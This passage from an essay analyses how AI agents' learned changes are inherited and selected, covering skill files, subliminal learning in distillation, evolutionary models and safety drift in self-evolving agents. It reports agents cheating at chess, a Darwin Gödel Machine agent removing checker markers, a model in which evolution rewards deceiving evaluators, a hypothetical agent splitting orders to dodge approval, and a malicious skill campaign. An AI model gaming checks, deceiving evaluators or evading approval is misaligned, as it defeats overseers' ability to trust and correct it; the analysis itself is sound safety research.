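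Patel made a more detailed prediction on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025. He expected laboratories to release what they would call continual learning in 2026, and expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The first part has partly come true. Cursor retrains Composer on customers' reactions and start-ups sell similar services, but Patel seems to have had in mind a release from a leading laboratory. Nobody can judge the second part before about 2030.

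He also argued from how laboratories spend their money. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes his point that they pay whole supply chains of companies to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. This is decent evidence about what laboratories needed in 2025, but weaker evidence about how soon models could learn on the job, because even a model that could do so would pick up one firm's spreadsheets faster if it already knew Excel.

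So far, the evidence best fits the modest forecast in *When Memories Get Good* that learning through notes and long context windows will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Such learning would not require companies to change how they handle model weights.

### Why companies keep weights fixed, and why they might stop

Testing is probably the strongest reason not to update a deployed model's weights. The talk abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model. A company that updated its weights every day would have to repeat its safety tests every day or accept out-of-date results. Tablan and colleagues list this repeated checking, along with training infrastructure and the risk of forgetting, among the reasons weight updates are prohibitive for many organisations.

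Customers also expect consistency. As Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, puts it, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He warns that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. A support team would then struggle to reproduce a fault, since its own copy of the model might not have it.

Personal weights are expensive to serve, too. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so full copies for a million users would need 200 petabytes. Providers would also lose the money they save by running many users' requests through the same weights together. Small LoRA modules avoid most of the extra storage, but Transformer notes that they suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

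Learning from user feedback also creates a security risk. Transformer points out that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights.

Developers have reason to let models learn in service mostly because retraining is expensive, since it usually has to include the old material as well as the new. In some industries that isn't practical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines produce too much sensor data for a manufacturer to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives tested. These are narrow prediction models whose errors are easier to measure than a language model's, so learning in service may well become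 normal in such systems first.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed think the pressure is more fundamental. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but the results on language models justify much less confidence.

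Investors expect demand for models that are retrained on user feedback. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation for a platform that retrains open models this way. Its customers include Nvidia, which is also an investor, and Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. The founders say people must keep control of the training.

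For now, memory lets companies get some of these benefits without changing the weights, so change inside running systems is most likely to grow in files and scaffolds. Memory doesn't remove the security objection, since a malicious user can try to plant a false entry. Spark has a filter to reject malicious contributions, but the banking experiment supplied only accurate feedback, so it didn't test how well the store withstands deliberately misleading feedback.

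## Checking whether learned changes are passed on

Suppose one of the purchasing agents discovers that if it splits a large order into small ones, no manager has to approve it. If the operator later shuts the agent down and deletes its files, the trick is lost, however many deals it helped to close. Another agent may rediscover it, but will have to start from scratch. If the operator instead makes fifty copies of the agent, all fifty start out with the trick, some may improve on it, and the operator can copy those next. Selection can build on a learned change only if something copies it. This is Lewontin's condition of inheritance, applied to what an agent learned while running. It is usually called Lamarckian inheritance, after Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

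Learned changes can pass from one AI system to another in at least five ways:

| Route | What passes | How faithfully | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forking an agent with its memory | All its files | Exactly | The operator |
| Exporting memory to another assistant or a newer model | Notes or a summary | Partly | The user and the company that receives the memory |
| Publishing a skill or instruction file | One procedure | Often exactly, often with edits | The author and whoever installs it |
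| Training the next model on usage data | Patterns from many users' sessions | Poorly for most single lessons | The developer |
| Training one model on another's outputs | Patterns in the outputs, sometimes including unintended traits | Partly | The developer of the new model |

### Forks and exports

A fork starts with every note the original agent had, including mistakes, and the two then learn separately. This matters because selection requires differences between copies, and exact copying alone produces none. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that models that copy their own weight files therefore replicate but cannot evolve. Agents that learn between rounds of forking do differ, and new forks inherit those differences.

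An export usually contains text, and the receiving product may keep only part of it, as with Claude's experimental import feature. Even a perfect copy of the text may not reproduce the behaviour, because a different model will process it.

### How skills spread

Skill files are the easiest route to measure because so many are public. Anthropic introduced the common format in October 2025: a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, with instructions for a type of task, and sometimes scripts. In July 2026, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3.8 million of these files from 282,200 public projects on GitHub (*GitSkills*, 2026). The files contained only 1.88 million distinct texts, and the other 50.5 percent of files were byte-for-byte copies.

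In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after someone copies a skill. They compared 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh with 23,199 skills in 5,876 software projects, and linked two skills if their names matched and their texts were similar enough. In 70.3 percent of the 3,709 links they found, the project's text was nearly identical to the registry's.

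The projects never modified 53 percent of the software engineering skills they adopted. In 40.2 percent of those cases, the registry's version had since changed and the project's copy had not. Where both versions had changed, 62.3 percent of the copies diverged from the registry's version instead of incorporating its update. So correcting a faulty skill in the registry leaves many faulty copies in use.

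Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, used software that recognises a copy even after someone has renamed or edited it. Of 137,470 public skills, 66.8 percent had at least one close relative, and 95.3 percent of the related pairs had different authors. Of the related pairs that shared a name, 97 percent differed in some way. The study counted different things from Gao and colleagues, so this result does not necessarily contradict the near-identical copies they found. If ten projects each change a different line of one skill, all 45 pairs among them differ, although every copy is nearly identical to the original. Zhu and colleagues also warn that similar skills need not have a common ancestor, since two authors can write similar instructions independently.

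Zhu and colleagues' work on malware shows that overall similarity between skills is a poor guide to whether they share a particular trait. In January 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc introduced more than 1,200 malicious skills into the agent platform OpenClaw. The researchers found 22 skills that install the campaign's data-stealing program. These skills had very close relatives, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but most of the relatives contained only the legitimate instructions. Only three of the links from these skills led to another skill with the malicious code.

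Together these studies show that skills spread by copying and that many copies keep most of their content. They don't show how much of that content agents learned, since people write skills too. Destefanis and colleagues list as an open question what share of skills agents create or maintain. A copied skill may also have no effect, because the model picks which skills to load based on their descriptions and may never pick that one.

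### Training on usage data

Cursor's Composer shows how learned behaviour can reach a new model through usage data, which passes on habits common to many sessions much better than one agent's discoveries. A habit that earns reward across many customers' sessions can enter the next version within hours. A lesson from one customer's project, such as which prices are in cents, is a tiny part of billions of tokens and may have no effect on the next version. The developer also influences what is passed on by choosing which sessions to train on and what to reward.

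### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is a common way to make a smaller or cheaper model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits that the teacher's outputs never mention, an effect they named subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the main experiments:

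1. **Make a teacher.** The researchers instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. **Generate data.** The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. **Filter.** Software rejects anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 answers.
4. **Train two students.** Both start from the same original model as the teacher. One trains on the teacher's numbers, and the control trains on numbers from a model that received no such instruction.
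5. **Compare.** The researchers ask both students to name their favourite animal.

With Qwen2.5-7B, most students named their teacher's favourite animal more often than the control did, but those whose teachers favoured dogs, elephants or tigers named it less often. The effect was larger for politicians. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell trait-bearing numbers from control numbers, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50. But another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

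The teacher and student normally have to share a base, meaning that both started from the same trained model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts Cloud and colleagues' finding that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why it matters whether the teacher and student share a base. The model's answer about numbers is u + v, its preference for owls is v, and both weights start at 0. Suppose training raises the teacher's v to 1, which raises both its preference for owls and its number answer from 0 to 1. The student starts at u = v = 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number answer. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until u = v = 0.5, so the student gets half the teacher's preference for owls. In a model with a different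 base, the preference for owls might depend on another weight, which training on numbers would not change.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss. But using a different base model doesn't guarantee safety. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families.

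Skills and harmful behaviour can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 percent. They then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, and the student reached 59.8 percent. In another experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. That student also had access to the teacher's probabilities for each token, which somebody training on published text would not have.

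*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that the same kind of transfer occurs when agents learn from records of other agents' actions. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that more data can make the transfer stronger.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. In their tests, it appeared when they trained a small LoRA module but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setup, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers under the prompt from its training, but in only 12.9 percent with an empty prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. These findings limit the risk but don't remove it, because LoRA is in common use.

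### What survives repeated copying

Vo and colleagues tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those numbers, then wrote the numbers for the next copy, for ten rounds. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. After the first round, each student kept on average about 90 percent of its predecessor's rate. A notes file would have reached the tenth round unchanged. The researchers picked two of the three teachers because unusually many of their outputs passed the filter, so these chains may not be typical.

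With an empty system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements inside the network still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. An assessor who tests a successor under only one set of instructions could therefore miss an inherited trait.

Hintze's experiments add selection. He worked mostly with tiny language models, of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, that reproduce through a string of text he calls the genome:

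1. The experimental environment, which he calls the box, runs the string as a program.
2. The program builds a new model and trains it to write out the same string.
3. The box prompts the new model and records the string it writes, including any errors.
4. That string starts the next cycle.

Each generation inherits the string but has to build its weights again. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring strings were exact copies, and the errors in the rest were all fatal. Hintze then added harmless comments to the string. When an error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, all 20 offspring of that model inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

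The box ran the programs, provided the computing power, drew the samples and kept each model in a sandbox. In the experiments with selection, it also measured the offspring. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genomes.

To see what selection preserves, Hintze followed three lineages with different extra content. One carried a controller, a line of 64 letters that steers a simulated agent to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. He selected offspring by their score on this task, which rose from 47.5 percent to 100 percent in 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect selection. After 300 steps, errors had changed 26 of the fact lines, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. The last carried a short story, which lost its title and many of its words. The story is a less clear example of neutral drift because selection in that lineage favoured copies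 that used fewer resources, and a shorter story took fewer resources to copy.

Hintze concludes that selected content adapts while the rest drifts. Even the copying code decayed in the controller's lineage, where one error doubled the resources needed to make a copy without affecting the task score. An agent's safety rules could decay in the same way if each round of copying summarizes them and loses detail. If the operator selects purchasing agents only for speed, a rule about asking managers could disappear because nobody checks for it. Copying the files exactly would avoid this problem.

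These models are very unlike agents in ordinary use. They do little besides copy a string, and their inherited changes come from copying errors, not experience. A company, not the agent, normally trains an agent's successor. Hintze also had a real but small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach a new model from scratch. After about two days on a data-centre processor, the new model copied the genome almost perfectly but scored only about a third as far above chance on benchmarks as its parent. He considers evolving a population of good copies infeasible for now. A model could instead copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a collection of text that it inherits and varies. This would be closer to Lamarckian inheritance, but he did not test it.

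### Contemporaries and merged memories

In the experiments by Vo and colleagues and by Hintze, traits pass from parent to successor. Skills can also pass between agents in service at the same time, much as bacteria pass genes to their neighbours. When passed from parent to successor, the order-splitting trick spreads only as fast as operators copy the agents that have it. But if an agent published it as a skill, it could reach thousands of agents overnight without any of them being replaced, even if the agent that wrote it had no successors. A skill with an appealing description might even spread among agents whose work it makes worse.

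Merging memories makes descent harder to trace. Suppose one agent has the note "orders under $50 can go straight through" and another has "this supplier's orders don't need approval". An operator combines their files, and the software condenses the two notes into "routine orders don't need approval". The merged agent now has two parents and a rule that neither of them had.

A shared store such as Spark goes further by giving a new agent lessons from every contributor. The new agent no longer resembles one parent more than the others, so agents differ little in what they inherit and selection has little to act on. Individual entries can still have their own lines of descent, but an operator can follow them only if the store records where each entry came from. Vo and colleagues leave open whether mixing several lines would weaken or reinforce traits that pass through training data.

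### A test for heritability

An assessor can find out whether one learned item is heritable by copying the agent, removing the item and comparing behaviour:

1. Choose the item and write down what it should change. For the order-splitting note, this could be the share of large orders that the agent splits.
2. Make two copies of the agent, disconnect both from shared stores and prevent them from saving anything new. Delete the note from one and give both the same tasks, as in the earlier deletion check.
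3. Pass on each copy's memory by the route in question, for example by importing it into a newer assistant, and give the two successors the same tasks.
4. Calculate how much of the effect came through:

share passed on = (successor with item − successor without) / (parent with item − parent without)

If the parent splits 80 percent of large orders with the note and 20 percent without it, the note's effect is 60 points. If the corresponding figures for its successors are 50 and 20 percent, the effect is 30 points, so half of it has been passed on. With the original model as the baseline for both the parent and the successors, the same formula gives 48 percent for letter counting in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment and 56 percent for the first round of Vo and colleagues' owl chains.

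Some benchmarks already make the comparison in step 2. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes SkillsBench, which runs agents without skills, with curated skills and with model-written skills. Deleting an irrelevant note of similar length from a third copy is also worthwhile, in case shortening the file alone changes the agent's behaviour.

If the change is in the weights, the assessor has no note to delete and instead needs to compare two students, one trained on outputs from a teacher with the trait and one trained on outputs from a teacher without it. Removing every mention of the trait from the training data is not enough to stop it from being passed on, because the owl preference passed through data that contained only numbers.

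## Calculating how learning and selection combine

Suppose the operator deletes each purchasing agent's notes before copying the agent. The copies inherit nothing that the agent learned, so learned changes don't accumulate, but learning can still affect which agents the operator copies. An agent whose code helps it learn the job quickly will close more deals, so the operator will make more copies of it, and that code will spread. Biologists call this indirect influence the Baldwin effect, after J. M. Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

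### Searching for one good network

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a simulation to show how large the effect can be. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right. There are about a million combinations, and a network with 19 right connections is no more useful than one with none. Selection therefore can't favor any organism over the others until one gets all 20 right by luck.

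One gene controls each connection. A gene of type 1 fixes it correctly, a gene of type 0 fixes it wrongly, and a gene of type ? leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The simulation repeats this cycle:

1. **Start.** The software creates 1,000 organisms with random genes, on average half of them ?, a quarter 1 and a quarter 0.
2. **Learn.** Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its switch settings and stops if it finds the good network.
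3. **Reproduce.** The software chooses parents according to their fitness and mixes their genes. The offspring inherit the genes but not the switch settings, and there is no mutation.

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the fitness formula:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − guesses used) / 1,000

An organism that never finds the good network has a fitness of 1, and one born with it has a fitness of 20. For organisms without any wrong genes, the formula gives these averages:

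| Connections fixed correctly | Switches left to learn | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20.0 |

Without learning, only the last kind of organism would score above 1. Learning gives an organism with half the answer in its genes an advantage over one with a quarter of it, so selection can approach the full answer in stages.

Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem. According to Houghton's summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), with learning the wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations. That is roughly 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million combinations. The population then settled at about 55 percent correct genes and 45 percent switches.

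Hinton and Nowlan attribute the remaining switches to weak selection. A few guesses are enough to set the last few switches, so fixing them in the genes brings little benefit. The table supports this for the last five switches. But 45 percent of 20 is nine switches, and an organism with nine has an average fitness of only about 12. A likely further reason is that the first successful organisms passed on their switches along with their good genes. Once every organism has a switch at some position, a population without mutation cannot recover the correct gene there.

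*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that the organisms only guess at random, which is not learning in the usual sense. Belew treats their performance as a lower bound on what a realistic learner could do. A more demanding assumption is that each organism recognises the good network when it finds it. AI agents often lack such reliable feedback, and ACE's playbooks also depended on it.

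The effect also matters only where selection alone would work poorly. A coding benchmark that gives credit for every solved task already rewards partial progress, so learning adds less there. Learning would add more for a job in which many parts must work together before any of them is useful.

Houghton found that cooperation can play the same role as learning. He put 1,024 simulated agents into groups of four and counted a group as successful if, for each of 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes per agent rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then much more slowly, because a group whose members have 16 each already succeeds 97 percent of the time. AI agents that share a skill library could similarly make up for one another's missing skills. That would help useful traits build up but weaken selection against each agent's remaining weaknesses.

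Later theoretical studies disagree about whether learning speeds up or slows down selection. Either can happen, because selection acts on differences in success. Learning speeds selection up if it turns a small genetic difference into a large difference in success, as it does between 5 and 15 fixed connections, and slows selection down if it lets badly adapted individuals catch up.

### Two lineages after a change

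In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (draft dated November 2026), Lo and Zhao calculate what happens when badly adapted individuals catch up and pass on what they learned. They model two lineages, or lines of descent whose members behave alike, in an environment that suddenly changes.

A purchasing company can illustrate the model. Each month, every agent orders from supplier A or supplier B, and only one of the two delivers. The operator copies the agents that chose that supplier and retires the others. Let p be the probability that A delivers and f the probability that an agent in a given lineage chooses A. If all agents in a lineage always chose A, the lineage would die out in the first month that A failed. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if f equals p.

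Lo and Zhao measure poor fit by growth regret, which is the growth a lineage loses in each generation because f differs from p. With natural logarithms,

regret = p × log(p / f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

In their numerical example, p rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A lineage that still behaves as before, with f = 0.40, has a regret of 0.6 × log(1.5) + 0.4 × log(0.667), or 0.081. Moving halfway to the optimum, to f = 0.50, cuts the regret by about three quarters, to 0.020.

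When the change comes, one agent in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already behaves at 0.60. All the others are at 0.40. The regret of the whole population depends only on its average behaviour, and

average behaviour − 0.60 = share of the majority lineage × (the majority's behaviour − 0.60)

The population can adapt because the majority lineage shrinks or because its members change. The shrinking is variational change in Lewontin's sense. The learning is transformational, with the addition that offspring inherit it. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms:

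1. **Selection alone.** Both lineages keep their behaviour, and the adapted one grows faster. Its growth advantage per generation, D, equals the majority's regret of 0.081. In the long run the population's regret falls at a rate of 2D. The 2 is there because regret depends on the square of the distance to the optimum.
2. **Inherited learning.** In each generation, the majority also closes a fraction L of its distance to the optimum and passes the improvement on. With L = 0.10, its behaviour goes from 0.40 to 0.42 and then to 0.438. The long-run rate is −2 log(1 − L).
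3. **Self-directed search.** Before this learning step, each agent generates n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random part of the distance, up to a maximum that is one half in the example. An outside evaluator picks the best variant. This adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −log(1 − the part of the distance closed by the best variant).

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations until regret falls to 1% |
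|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.16 | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 0.21 | 22 |
| Search with one variant, then learning | 0.21 + 0.61 = 0.82 | 6.2 |

L covers both learning and inheritance. If agents close 20 percent of the distance in service and their successors receive half of that improvement, L is 0.10.

Each additional variant helps less than the one before. Five variants cut the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty cut it to about 3.7, because no single variant can close more than half the distance. If each variant uses 5 percent as many resources as a round of learning, total resource use in this example is lowest with five variants, or with two for an agent that learns much faster (L = 0.6).

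Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of their results, so their simulated figure of 145 generations is worth checking by hand. At an advantage of 0.081, a lineage needs about log(10,000) / 0.081, or 114 generations, to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. It needs another 27 to reach about 90 percent, where regret is down to 1 percent. The total is 141, close to the simulated figure.

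The check also shows that selection's long-run rate is not far below that of learning. Selection is slow mostly because the adapted lineage starts out rare and takes most of the 145 generations to become common. If a tenth of the agents had been adapted at the start, adapted agents would have made up half the population after about 27 generations instead of 114.

### Why learning weakens selection

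Inherited learning has the higher long-run rate only if

L > 1 − exp(−D)

In the example the threshold is 0.078, so an L of 0.10 only just passes.

Under selection alone, the adapted lineage keeps its full advantage. Once the majority learns, the advantage shrinks from 0.081 to 0.065 after one generation, 0.053 after two and 0.043 after three. It adds up to about 0.43 over all generations, which raises the lineage's share of the population from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1.5 in 10,000. The population ends up near the optimum, but almost none of its members descend from the agents that were adapted at the start.

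Slow learning can be worse than none. With L = 0.01, Lo and Zhao find that the population needs 223 generations, compared with 145 under selection alone. The majority learns too slowly to adapt quickly by itself, but fast enough to reduce the advantage that would have let the adapted lineage take over. By the same arithmetic as before, that lineage typically reaches only about 0.6 percent of the population. An operator who relies on selecting the best agents, but also lets all of them learn a little, may gain less from selection than expected.

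In this model, learning mostly replaces selection as the cause of change because every member of the majority learns the same thing at the same speed, which makes agents more alike. If lineages learn at different speeds, learning can make them differ for a time. Suppose two lineages both start at 0.40 with no growth difference, but one closes 5 percent of the distance per generation and the other 15 percent. After ten generations the faster learner has an advantage of about 0.026, roughly a third of D, and selection can act on it until the slower one catches up.

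### An evaluator with the wrong target

Search and learning need a target. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that uses the wrong target value, while success in the environment still depends on the right one. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers its checker used.

Suppose the evaluator's target in the supplier example is 0.50 instead of 0.60. The agents approach 0.50 at the same rate as before, 0.82. Within a few generations, nearly all of the error is gone by the evaluator's measure, but regret measured against the real optimum falls from 0.081 to 0.020 and stays there. Generating more variants only gets the agents to 0.50 sooner.

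Selection can still correct the population, because the small adapted lineage still behaves at 0.60 and grows slightly faster than the rest. The rate of correction is twice the regret at the wrong target, or 2 × 0.0201 ≈ 0.04. (This follows from Theorem 5, though Lo and Zhao don't work out this case.) The adapted lineage would need about 450 generations to reach half the population, and regret would take more than 500 to fall to 1 percent of its starting value, compared with 145 under selection alone. The flawed evaluator produces most of the improvement very quickly but greatly delays the rest.

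Selection corrects large errors much faster than small ones, though small errors do less damage per generation. An evaluator that aimed at 0.30, for example, would leave the agents worse off than when they started, with a regret of 0.19, but selection would then work at a rate of 0.38.

The correction depends on some agents that the evaluator has not changed. If the operator applied the same flawed training to all 10,000 agents, no adapted lineage would be left to grow. Keeping some older or independently trained agents in service would keep the correction possible, but the operator would have to judge them by real results, not by the evaluator's scores.

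### When AIs design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage moves step by step along a single scale. An AI that designs its successor could produce something very different from itself, and possibly worse. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this possibility. Each program designs new programs with certain probabilities, and those design further ones, so the possible designs form an endless branching tree. People control fitness, which here means how much computing power they give to a program's descendants.

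Average fitness does not necessarily rise in this model, even though people reward fitness. Suppose half the population is program A, with fitness 1, and half is program B, with fitness 3. The average is 2. B's descendants receive three quarters of the computing power, so if each program copies itself, the average rises to 2.5. If B instead designs successors with a fitness of only 1, the average falls to 1, even though selection favoured B.

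Evidence from real systems makes this plausible. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine study, a coding agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its best descendant would perform. AIDE² rejected most proposed rewrites.

Long-run success therefore depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line grows per generation. After four generations, a program with fitness 4 whose descendants all have fitness 1 has a line four times its original size, while a program with fitness 2 whose descendants also have fitness 2 has a line sixteen times its original size.

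Harris looks for a condition under which fitness must rise. If every program has some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as good as itself, long-run growth has a lower bound. But average fitness can still keep going up and down, so this condition isn't enough.

The stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest value that any line of designs can reach, and nearly all programs end up close to that value.

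Suppose, for example, that the highest fitness is 10 and each program turns a tenth of its offspring into locked copies, which no longer change. Locked copies with that fitness multiply by 10 in each generation. An unlocked program with the same fitness leaves at most nine unlocked offspring, even if all its new designs are as good as it is. The locked copies therefore grow relative to the unlocked programs by a factor of 10/9 per generation, or about tenfold in 22 generations. In the long run they make up almost the whole population, so the guarantee comes from copies that have stopped changing.

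Saved model weights and archived agent code can act as locked copies if the operator keeps running them unchanged. An agent that keeps learning or editing itself can't act as a locked copy, because its fitness may change and its successors may differ from it, so Harris's guarantee doesn't apply to a population made up only of such agents.

A population of programs can have high average fitness and still be dangerous. Harris notes that if one program with zero fitness could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome could be disastrous even as average fitness converges on its maximum. Without an upper limit on fitness, very unfit programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population.

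### Rewarding deception

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is its real usefulness plus its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it. A program can have any amount of either, and neither affects the design of the other. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, evolution drives both to their maximum.

If usefulness can contribute at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 13, and only a program that is both fully useful and fully deceptive reaches it. A fully useful, honest program has a fitness of 10. The ratio of such honest programs to those with a fitness of 13 shrinks by a factor of 10/13 each generation, so after ten generations only about 7 percent of the original ratio is left. This can happen without any program intending it, because people give more computing power to programs that make a better impression, even when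 deception produces part of that impression.

The conclusion depends heavily on how usefulness and deception combine in the fitness calculation. If evaluators sometimes caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, deception would no longer add a fixed bonus and could lower fitness. Deception might also take effort away from useful work, whereas in the model a program can have the maximum of both.

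Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective task results instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but he acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, for example, an agent removed the markers that an automatic checker relied on. Objective tests also leave out qualities that people can recognise but cannot yet measure, so the proposal seems safest for narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

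### Testing the assumptions

Neither paper fits its model to data from real AI systems, so the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that every lesson and every variant moves behaviour towards the evaluator's target. But AI agents also learn wrong lessons, such as the purchasing agent's rule that all prices are in cents. Suppose three in four lessons close 10 percent of the remaining distance to the target and the fourth widens it by 10 percent. The rate for learning then drops from 0.21 to about 0.11, below the 0.16 for selection alone. Search is more robust to such errors because an evaluator can reject a bad variant before the agent uses it.

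Leaving mutation out of the model makes selection look weaker than it is. If no agent is adapted at the start, selection alone can never adapt the population. In practice, developers release new agents and copying errors occur, so the missing behaviour may appear later. Leaving out mutation also makes bad behaviour look easier to get rid of, because a trait that people remove completely never returns in the model.

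Lo and Zhao say their results extend to more than two lineages, but adding lineages would not by itself account for agents exchanging skills, which could spread a behaviour without any lineage growing. Harris leaves out communication between AIs, merged code and programs that adjust to one another. These omissions matter because agents already copy skills from public registries and can share one memory store.

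The assumption that matters most for people is that 0.60 is the "right" behavior. In Lo and Zhao's model, it is right only because lineages that behave that way grow fastest, which doesn't make it good for people. Suppose people want the agents to behave at 0.50, perhaps because that involves more checking, while the market rewards 0.60. For them, the evaluator that aims at 0.50 has the correct target. Search and learning take the agents there within a few generations, and the "correction" by selection slowly moves them away from it.

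That gives the operator time to find and remove the faster-growing lineage while it is still rare, but how much time depends on the length of a generation. 450 generations would take about three months at Cursor's interval of five hours, and about 60 years at seven weeks, the median time between new leaders on Epoch AI's index. Neither interval comes from a contest between two lineages of this kind, but the comparison shows how much the available time depends on how often operators copy and replace their agents.

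## Testing whether an agent's behaviour drifts as it learns

In Lo and Zhao's model, a harmful behaviour can spread if the market rewards the agents that have it. But a purchasing agent that nobody copies or compares with another could pick up the same behaviour by learning as it works. Drift here means a lasting change in behaviour that comes from an agent's own learning and that nobody chose. Several laboratory studies have found it, mostly in agents that become more willing to act when they should refuse or check first.

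### Before and after learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four parts of an agent that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows in a task). These are some of their results:

| What changed | Agent | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero (7B coding version) | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
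| Model | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, which repairs software | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, on coding problems | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute-Zero sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. SE-Agent's weights stayed fixed, but it wrote down strategies from three rounds of software repair, and the researchers put those notes in its context window. SE-Agent's refusal rate for malicious requests then fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of those requests that succeeded rose by 20 points, so more than half of the lost refusals did not turn into successful attacks.

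AFlow tries out different workflows and keeps the one that scores best, so the workflow result is not evidence of drift without competition. The winning workflow generated three answers to each request and tended to pick the most detailed, which for a malware request could be the most harmful.

To test tool-making, Shao and colleagues had agents on eight models make a tool for one task and then gave them a similar but riskier task. On average, 65.5 percent of the outcomes were unsafe. Agents evidently write and reuse insecure tools, but the test has no "before" score, so we can't tell whether they get worse with experience.

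### Later studies and newer models

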